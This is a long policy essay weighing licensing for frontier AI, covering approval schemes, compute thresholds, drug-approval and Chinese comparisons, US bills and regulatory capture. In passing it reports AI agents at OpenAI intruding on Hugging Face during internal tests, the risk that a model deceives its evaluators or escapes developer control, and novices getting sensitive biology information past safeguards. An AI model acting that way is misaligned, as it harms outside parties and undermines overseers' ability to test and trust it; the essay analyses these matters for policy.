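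This supports requiring companies, during development, to use secure test environments, monitor internal models closely and promptly report near misses to someone outside the company. OpenAI afterwards invited in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The behaviour began in May, and a regulator with the power to investigate could have decided for itself which dates to examine.

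Supporters of liability can also cite this case, because the victim is a known company and OpenAI, the company responsible, has admitted what happened and can afford to pay for an intrusion. The intrusion also wasn't a disaster on the scale described in the definition of frontier AI.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The April 2025 version of that framework requires safeguards before release for models one level below Critical, and also during development for Critical models. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, but planned to limit its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The designation is evidence for testing models before release and basing safeguards on the results. It is weaker evidence than an outside finding, because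 OpenAI set the threshold and decided that the model had crossed it.

The sceptics were closer to the truth about timing. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that regulators assume the generation after GPT-4 might be dangerous, but OpenAI did not report a Critical model until three years and several generations later. A strict permission rule in 2023 would have delayed a number of models that, as far as anyone knows, did no severe harm.

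### Biology: a trial with novices

The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 77 of them could use leading language models and the web, while the other 76 could use only the web. Both groups attempted tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence.

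The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five people without them (6.6 per cent) did. The difference is not significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so safeguards do not explain the result.

But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with language models did get further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range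 from 0.74 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants were novices, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect on computer-based biology problems. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The larger and smaller effects are compatible if language models are better at supplying knowledge than at teaching hands-on skills.

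Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. By that standard, the laboratory trial gives a regulator little reason to block a mid-2025 model over what novices might do with it. The trial is a good reason to require tests with people as well as written tests, because its novices struggled in the laboratory when language models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests. Zhang's result also supports a duty to check before release whether a model's safeguards stop ordinary users.

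## How would a licence for frontier AI work?

Most people who asked for licences in 2023 said little about what an applicant would have to do. Anderljung and colleagues went into more detail, and they saw licensing as only one part of a larger system. Officials need safety standards to judge developers against, information about who is training what, and a way to make developers comply.

### Standards, information and enforcement

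Developers, academics, experts on AI safety and ethics, and consumer representatives would write the standards together, starting from practices labs had already tried. Governments could speed this up by funding research on tests and demanding well-tested systems when they buy AI. Lawmakers could later make the standards compulsory.

Officials might first ask developers to disclose information voluntarily and later require reports, much as listed companies must publish their accounts. They could also audit developers and protect employees who report dangers. But a regulator that held the details of every frontier model would be an attractive target for spies, so Anderljung and colleagues want it to collect only what it clearly needs and share it with few people.

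Voluntary certification is the mildest way to get developers to comply. A supervisory authority could go further by naming developers that break the rules, fining them or shutting them out of the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of listed companies. A similar ban might worry the founders of a new lab more than a fine, because the lab has little turnover to fine and a ban would threaten their careers. These penalties all apply after a developer has broken a rule, whereas a licence requires the developer to show that it meets the standards before it goes ahead.

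### Permission to develop and permission to deploy

A deployment licence allows a developer to release a model, and the developer keeps the licence only while meeting the safety standards. A development licence comes earlier and can cover a whole company or a single training run.

Anderljung and colleagues thought that a deployment licence alone might be inadequate, because someone may steal a model before its release, and its developer may use it internally or never release it. For example, a developer might keep a model for itself and sell only what the model helps to invent.

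Aviation is one of the few industries that need permission at the development stage. In the United States, anyone testing an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must fly it under restrictions, because an aircraft can crash during a test as easily as on a commercial flight.

The regulator has to decide on a development licence without test results, and a lab could move abroad to avoid applying for one. Moving would not exempt the lab from a deployment licence, which can cover every model on sale in the country, wherever the developer trained it.

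### One model's path to release

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full approval scheme for frontier AI, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Together with the safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, it gives a fairly complete picture of what a lab would go through.

Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that Anderljung and colleagues offer as one option, and a lab plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The plan alone brings the lab under the law, so the lab registers the project and applies for what *Certified Safe* calls a Training Authorization. In the application, it describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's capabilities will grow during training.

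The lab can base these estimates on small versions of the model, which are cheap to train. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest limiting how far each new model can exceed the largest one developers know to be safe. They do not give a figure, but if the limit were four times the compute and the largest known safe model had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a new model could use up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be just enough for this lab to go ahead.

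Before training starts, the regulator also verifies the agreed safety and security measures. Security matters this early because anyone who steals the weights can use the model without being bound by the licence's conditions.

Training can take several months, and labs usually save copies of the model along the way. Testing these copies shows whether dangerous abilities are appearing sooner than the lab predicted. Meanwhile, the regulator and the lab draw up a Certification Basis, a list of requirements that this model must meet before release, and the lab plans an experiment for each one. One requirement might be that the model gives novices no significant help in making a pathogen, and the experiment might be a larger version of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Tailoring the list makes sense because nobody can write one list for every general-purpose model, but it also lets the lab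 negotiate for easy requirements.

After training, the lab carries out the experiments. Anderljung and colleagues want it to assess the model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer or user intends. They expect controllability to be harder to test, partly because a model might deceive its evaluators.

Outside experts then examine the model. They need skill in drawing out hidden abilities, access to the tools customers will have, and enough time and money. They also have to publish their results or send them to a regulator. A shallow audit can do harm by reassuring people without finding out much.

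The regulator can then do more than simply approve or refuse. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

| Finding | Their example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology and some high-school ones | No extra restrictions under frontier AI rules |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on who may receive the weights, and close monitoring for perhaps 12 months |
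| Severe risks in some uses, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps to develop vaccines but, without safeguards, could also help someone get around them | Release with strong safeguards, which need testing too |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release |

The first example describes a much weaker model than the ones labs sell today, so most new frontier models would probably fall under the second or third outcome. The regulator would then mainly set conditions and check that they are met. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator write the conditions on a "model deployment card", which would come with instructions for keeping the model safe after release.

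If users later discover a new ability, the lab repeats the assessment, and the model may move to a stricter category. The regulator can suspend or withdraw the licence, but this only works if the lab still controls the weights. Anderljung and colleagues add that developers should avoid uses where suddenly withdrawing the model would be dangerous, as it might be if a hospital had come to depend on it.

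A government may also suspend a model it never licensed. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Anthropic's own draft bill, which became public in October, would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge for a suspension. It would allow one only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Unlike a licence, which requires the lab to show that its model is safe enough to release, the draft would require the government to show that the model is dangerous.

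### The verdict of *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* concludes that approval regulation is promising but not ready. Labs already develop models in a fairly standard sequence, so a regulator could add checks without redesigning the process. Because few companies can afford to train frontier models, the regulator would have few applications to review. Labs also know much more about their models than the government does, and an application process would force them to share that knowledge.

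Licensing has serious difficulties, however. A lab might secretly use an unapproved model internally. Nobody has a complete list of the requirements a model should meet before release, or reliable experiments to show that it meets each one. A compute threshold may let dangerous models through or catch safe ones, and the process could slow American companies down. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for urgent work on better tests, release conditions and ways to track compute use.

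It points to aviation as proof that approval can work. American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But aircraft engineers had decades of crashes to learn from, and they agree on what counts as a crash. Regulators of frontier AI would start with neither advantage, so the missing tests and conditions seem a bigger obstacle than the paperwork.

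### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of licensing most often compare it to drug approval. *Certified Safe* recounts how drug approval began in the United States. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug after checking its taste, smell and appearance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to object, and it could not demand proof that a drug worked. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress gave the FDA more time and the power to require that proof.

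Today a drug company needs the FDA's permission twice. Before it tests a drug on people, it sends the agency its laboratory results and trial plan, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trials. The company then usually tests the drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and often thousands after that. If the results are good, it applies for permission to sell the drug for a particular use. The FDA can approve the drug with warnings, order further studies and withdraw approval later. These two permissions resemble a development licence and a deployment licence for frontier AI.

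In both the drug and AI industries, the company knows more about its product than anyone else, and the public cannot judge the product's safety by looking at it. Drug companies pay for most of the tests, but the regulator decides what counts as evidence. Approved products still need monitoring. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

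But a drug stays the same after approval, while a lab may update its model every few weeks. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for a particular illness, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses. Patients want a drug to work safely, so a trial with typical patients can predict what will happen in ordinary use. A trial with typical users is little help in predicting what a determined attacker will do with a model. A drug trial mainly endangers its participants, but a model test can harm an outside company, as happened in the Hugging Face intrusion.

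Drugs can also be recalled, but inspectors could not recover the copies of a model whose weights were on the internet. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine.

### China's filing system

China already checks AI services before companies offer them to the public. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most public chatbots. The company applies through its provincial internet regulator, and the Cyberspace Administration of China makes the final decision.

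Despite its name, "filing" works in practice like a deployment licence, because officials can test a model and send it back. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie to the general public only at the end of August 2023, once it had approval.

A technical standard of February 2024 set pass marks. A company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of them filed that year.

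So a government can check hundreds of AI services before release without stopping an industry from growing. But the Chinese tests mostly concern what a model says. The standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and violations of "core socialist values". Checking whether a chatbot refuses a political question is much easier than finding out whether it could help someone build a weapon. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public, so a lab could train and use a very capable model internally without filing.

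China's system also bears out Anderljung and colleagues' worry that, under their own proposal, governments could abuse the power to approve models. An official who can block a model for being dangerous may also be able to block it for its political answers.

### Immature tests and scarce experts

The most common practical objection in 2023 was that the tests were not good enough. Evaluators relied on one-off methods and personal judgement, and a model might behave differently in a test than in real use. Anderljung and colleagues largely agreed, but replied that governments should invest in tests first. Their second outcome, for models with no known severe risk but much uncertainty, also gives a regulator a way to act on an inconclusive result. Poor tests are a good argument against a fixed pass mark but a weaker one against making labs test their models and report the results, since that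 is how the tests would improve.

A regulator also needs people who understand frontier models, and the labs can pay them more. Without such people it has to rely on what the companies tell it, which makes capture more likely. Anderljung and colleagues suggest consulting independent experts, rotating officials between roles and making them wait before they can work for companies they have regulated. However, an engineer may turn down a government job if the waiting period would keep her out of the industry afterwards.

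American lawmakers have tried to get around the shortage by assigning the work to agencies that already employ scientists or security experts. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill of November 2026 under which the National Security Agency would review models. The bill's Democratic sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argued that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Anthropic's draft bill would use private evaluators instead. According to CNA, labs could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators that rely on labs for income may still hesitate to displease them.

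The shortage also affects how detailed the standards should be. A rule might require labs to run a particular test and stay below a particular score. Labs would know what to do and officials could easily check it, but the test might be out of date within a year, and a lab could train its model to do well on it. A principle might require labs to show that a model gives no significant help to weapon makers. That would last longer, but labs would have to guess what satisfies it, and officials would have more to decide. The tailored list in *Certified Safe* is a sensible compromise, since it turns general aims into specific requirements for each model, but it only works if the officials who negotiate it know as much as the lab's engineers.

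### Compute thresholds that age

Better algorithms can make a compute threshold out of date within a few years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

With a threefold improvement each year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

three years later. That is less than the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters. A lab could therefore match a model that had once been at the threshold while using less than 4 per cent of the compute that triggers the law.

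Nobody knows the rate exactly. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about four times a year.

| Improvement each year | Compute needed after three years to match 10^26 FLOP |
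|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2.8 times | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 5.3 times | 6.7 × 10^23 |

A fixed compute threshold gradually becomes wrong, whether the law is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of risk or only the leading models. For the first purpose, lawmakers should lower the threshold each year. For the second, they have to raise it, because the compute used in training has grown more than fourfold a year, according to *Certified Safe*. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that fell threefold each year would be at 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, and one that rose fourfold would be at 6.4 × 10^27, about 1,700 times higher.

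Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by a formula based on how well new models perform on standard tests. They also consider exempting any model expected to be less capable than one already known to be safe, but a new algorithm or better data could make that comparison unreliable. Open weights create another gap, because someone could take a published model just below the threshold and train it further. Anderljung and colleagues suggest some minimum rules for publishing models that used a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold.

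Another option is to base the trigger on spending. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* describes a House bill that would apply once a company spent $2 billion on AI development within five years. Better algorithms would not weaken this trigger in the same way, but it would miss a new lab that had built a dangerous model cheaply.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

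Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would create something close to a licence, but would give the government less power than the company licences in their 2023 framework. It would apply to developers once they take steps to start training an AI system with more than 10^26 operations, so a new lab would have duties before it had a product.

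The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever information the department needed, which could include code, training data and model weights. The department would offer classified tests in which skilled attackers would try to get past the model's safeguards. It would also look for signs of deception, loss of control and usefulness as a weapon, and would give each developer a report on the risks.

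No one could release a covered system, including by publishing its weights, without first meeting these duties. The bill sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, for breaking the rules, and no maximum. The minimum would ruin many new labs, but a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could afford it.

However, the bill does not require a model to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model even after an alarming report, so the government would gain information but no clear power to block the release. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so it is unclear how long a cooperative developer would have to wait. The Energy Department could propose a new definition to replace the 10^26 threshold as it becomes outdated, but Congress would have to pass a law approving it, which would be slow.

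Licensing could follow. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing requirements. The department would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Gottheimer's bill comes closer to a deployment licence. According to MeriTalk, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on the developer following the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, much as drug companies could after 60 days under the 1938 law. This protects labs from indefinite delays, but if the agency were understaffed, models would be released before it had finished checking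 them.

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. Wider talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked a separate bill by the Democratic senator Mark Warner.

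The Democrats then won both chambers. Lau and colleagues give them 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Congress has not passed the Risk Evaluation Act. If it doesn't do so before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

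## Would licensing shut out new labs and protect the established ones?

A licence would burden a new lab more than an established one. The cost of tests and paperwork is probably the smaller part of the problem. A long wait for permission, officials who prefer companies they know, and conditions that rule out open weights could all do more damage. In 2023 several critics accused the largest labs of wanting licences to keep rivals out. Most large AI companies have since lobbied for fewer binding rules, which doesn't fit that accusation very well.

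### The case against licensing

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of the pause letter, argued against licensing in June 2023 in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They thought it infeasible because malicious developers would ignore it. Governments could catch them only by watching data centres ever more closely as training became cheaper, so licensing would delay them by a few years at most. They thought it ineffective because it would leave only a handful of companies building the best models. Thousands of apps would then share one model's security flaws, and a job applicant whom that model scored poorly might be rejected everywhere.

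A rule that nobody can enforce would shut out only those who chose to obey it, so both claims can be true if honest start-ups comply and criminals don't. But Narayanan and Kapoor's example of cheap training, the open model Falcon, was not a frontier model. Its developers used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the cloud prices they quote. With 40 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, Falcon needed about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a ninetieth of the figure for GPT-4. Someone could hide a project of that size. Hiding one the size of GPT-4 would have been much harder in 2023, though it gets easier each year.

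Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, was more worried about power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he replied to Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on safety will end up allowing the public only a restricted service, while people inside the company keep the full model. If AI became as powerful as its regulators feared, that unequal access would itself be dangerous, and rivals would try to steal the model or train their own for private use. Howard preferred to regulate risky uses, protect sensitive infrastructure, and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to it.

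This objection is strongest against a deployment licence on its own, because a company could still use a model internally when the public is not allowed to have it. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which began in OpenAI's internal tests, weakens Howard's other main argument, that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Howard could reply that testing a model with working tools counts as using it, but then a law on uses would have to cover what labs do before release.

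Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubted that a licence would reduce the harm it was meant to prevent. In one widely reported exercise, students without scientific training had used chatbots for an hour to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. Guha's group at Stanford found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that governments might do better to control laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials. The comparison with Wikipedia was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but Zhang later found that language models made novices far more accurate on biology problems, which weakens it.

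In autumn 2023, more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, including LeCun, Narayanan, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, three people from Mistral and a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power. The letter does not mention licensing, and its signatories differed over how developers should release open models. In a statement for the US Senate, however, Mozilla's Mark Surman warned that restrictive licensing would turn a few dominant companies into "AI's gatekeepers".

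### What compliance would cost

Suppose that a licence costs every lab $20 million a year for tests, audits, security and staff. (The figure is made up.) The burden is the cost divided by what the lab spends:

| Lab's annual spending | Compliance cost | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $20 million | 20 per cent |
| $10 billion | $20 million | 0.2 per cent |

The smaller lab loses a fifth of the money it could have spent on chips and researchers. The larger one would hardly notice.

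Published estimates are much lower. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the European Parliament's draft rules for foundation models, the strictest version then under negotiation. It allowed for five extra employees for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. It took the figures for the last two from the European Commission, which had put a quality management system at about €330,000.

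| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34 per cent |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07 per cent |

The larger model requires about 33 times the investment of the smaller one, but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much. So the critics are right that most of the cost is fixed and falls harder on smaller developers, but even the smaller developer pays little.

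The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its method makes the burden look light because it counts the price of buying the chips and a year of salaries as part of the investment. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP at only about $100 million. The same compliance cost would be about 1.4 per cent of that (ignoring the difference between euros and dollars), which is 20 times The Future Society's figure but still bearable.

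In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers planning a training run above 10^26 operations and from owners of very large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2024). It estimated that reporting alone would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's time. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, still objected that quarterly reports were too heavy a burden and asked for one or two a year (CCIA, 2024).

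Neither estimate covers a full licence. A regulator might demand large trials with human participants, or security good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, and $20 million could then be too low. But frontier training already costs far more than that. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass a billion dollars for the largest models by 2027 if the trend continues. The $20 million in the example would be 2 per cent of the cost of such a run, so a lab that could raise the money for the run could also raise the money to comply.

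### Delay and discretion

Waiting for a license could hurt a new lab more than meeting the requirements for one. Guha and colleagues cite drug approval as an example of how long a regulator can take. The median FDA review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications, possibly because the agency accepted weaker evidence.

A lab that spends $100 million a year and has nothing to sell would spend about $84 million during a 10.1-month wait. It could cut its spending, but not by much without losing staff. An established lab would meanwhile keep selling its previous model. Rivals would also catch up during the wait, because at Epoch AI's estimated rate of improvement, the compute needed to match the delayed model would fall by more than half.

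Gottheimer's bill would limit the review to 60 days, during which the same lab would spend about $16 million. Cutting the wait from 10 months to two would save the lab $68 million, more than three times the annual compliance cost in the example, so a firm deadline would help a new lab more than a short application form would.

The effect of officials' discretion is harder to measure. Guha and colleagues point out that regulators struggle to write standards for a model that has no particular task, and vague standards leave more to officials' judgement. Established labs have an advantage over new ones here because they have met those officials before and can show them earlier models. Refusing a new lab, or asking it for one more study, is also the safe choice for officials, because they will probably be blamed if they license it and a disaster follows, while few people will notice if it never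 opens.

Shutting out new labs is mainly a problem with company licences, which officials grant based on a company's people and plans. Release approval is fairer to newcomers in this respect, because an unknown lab can prove itself with its test results. But approval comes after the lab has already spent its investors' money.

### Open weights

A licence can ban open weights without mentioning them. Under most of the 2023 proposals, a licensed developer would have to watch for misuse, keep its safeguards in place and withdraw the model if the regulator told it to. A developer can't do these things once it has published the weights. Most new frontier models would probably need such conditions, so developers could publish the weights of very few.

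The loss would be greater for new labs. Publishing weights is a cheap way for an unknown company to win users and get outside help, as Mistral did with its first model in September 2023. Start-ups that build products on other people's open models would lose too. Even a reporting rule can be awkward for open projects. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) noted that these projects don't easily fit traditional ownership models, so it may be unclear who must file the report.

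Supporters of open models answer the safety argument by pointing to software, where outsiders have found and fixed many flaws because they could read the code. The comparison is only partly convincing. Software users can protect themselves by installing a fix, but if researchers find that an open model helps people make weapons, an attacker can keep using the unrepaired version. Openness still helps defenders learn what an attacker could do, which is very useful when the model is only moderately dangerous. The disagreement is about how dangerous a model has to be before the loss of control outweighs this benefit, which a compute threshold cannot settle.

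### Exemptions for small labs

The usual answer to the problem of cost is to exempt small developers, which a compute threshold does fairly well. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counted fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and argued that individuals, research centres and small organisations could not afford to approach a threshold of 10^26.

Lawmakers could also make the burden grow with a lab's size. A fee of 0.2 per cent of spending would cost the smaller lab in the example $200,000 and the larger one $20 million. Testing costs are harder to scale, because the experiments to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen cost much the same for a small lab as for a large one.

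An exemption based on company size can miss the labs that need watching. In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would have required licences only from "dominant" platforms, defined by their users and sales. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was relatively obscure until it released ChatGPT. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and adds that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small under a law that measures size by number of employees.

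Exempting a lab from regulation because it has little money protects newcomers from the cost, but it also leaves them unsupervised. Liability is weakest for these same labs because they can't pay large damages, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

The government could pay most of a small lab's testing costs while still requiring the tests. If it covered $18 million of the $20 million, the smaller lab's burden would fall from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, and supporting ten such labs would cost taxpayers $180 million a year. The Risk Evaluation Act would partly do this, since the Energy Department would test models itself. But if the department had too few testers, labs would have to wait, and new labs are the least able to withstand delays.

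Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommends a lighter approach than licensing, with incident reporting and third-party audits under government oversight. This would let officials check companies' claims without a large new agency. It would be easier on new labs, but officials would learn less about a lab that has not yet had an incident.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

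Some critics thought that established companies wanted regulation in order to shut out competitors. According to Business Insider, Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, accused the largest technology firms of using the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring about tough rules. On 29 October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. In a post that DailyAI reproduces, he also warned that regulating open-source AI out of existence would leave a few companies in control of what people read and see.

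Altman had told the Senate in May that he didn't want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source projects. But OpenAI had admitted that its decision to stop publishing its models was partly commercial. Fortune (2023) quotes Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected the dangers to become obvious within a few years.

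The accusers had interests as well. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away, and Ng ran a fund that starts AI companies. Everyone in this argument stood to gain from the policy they recommended, so the companies' actions when lawmakers wrote a bill are better evidence.

### California's SB 1047

The first serious attempt came in February 2024, when the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. The developer would then have had to assess whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, such as an attack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage, and could not have released it if that risk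 was unreasonable. From 2026, the developer would have needed an independent audit every year. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and allowed the state's attorney general to sue.

The bill contained many of the duties that a licence would enforce, but it was not a licence, because no official would have approved a model in advance. The $100 million threshold applied to the model, not the company, so the bill would have spared almost every start-up but covered a new lab as soon as it trained a model at the frontier.

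OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, though they might have been expected to support it if they wanted rules that would burden their rivals. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that a state law could slow innovation and drive people out of California. Meta was concerned about the bill's effect on open models. Anthropic first asked for changes, and after Wiener had made many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

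Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed the bill, though hardly any of the companies they had funded would have reached the threshold. Opponents feared that the risk of lawsuits would stop Meta from publishing the models that start-ups build on. This is an indirect version of the entry-barrier argument, and for most start-ups it is more plausible than the version based on compliance costs.

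Musk supported the bill in August 2024, though he said it was a tough call. His company xAI had a cluster in Memphis big enough to cross the bill's threshold, so the rules would soon have applied to his own new lab. The established companies mostly opposed the bill, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect on a simple view of regulatory capture, where established companies back rules that keep out new ones.

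The episode cannot prove that the 2023 calls for licensing were sincere. A company might want a federal licence it helps design and still reject a state law that exposes it to lawsuits. Musk is also an unusual founder, because he had warned about AI for years, was suing OpenAI at the time, and could afford auditors more easily than almost anyone else starting a lab.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The threshold he criticised was meant to address the concern that the bill would crush small companies, which he did not raise in his veto message.

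### Lobbying and campaign money since the veto

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

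The companies' allies then turned to elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state AI laws and wants a single national standard, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who gave in his own name. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political committees for state elections.

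In 2023 Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-signed the company's proposal for an international inspectorate, while Andreessen Horowitz, one of the biggest investors in start-ups, was among the loudest critics of licensing. By 2025 both were funding the same campaign. That alliance would be odd if licences had mainly been a way for OpenAI to keep out start-ups. The spending does fit a different kind of capture, in which companies use their influence to weaken rules or to replace strict state laws with a milder federal one. But it doesn't show what Altman or Brockman wanted two years earlier, when the politics were different and a licence was still only an idea. It also doesn't show whether a licence would have kept competitors out, since a rule can have that effect whatever its supporters intended.

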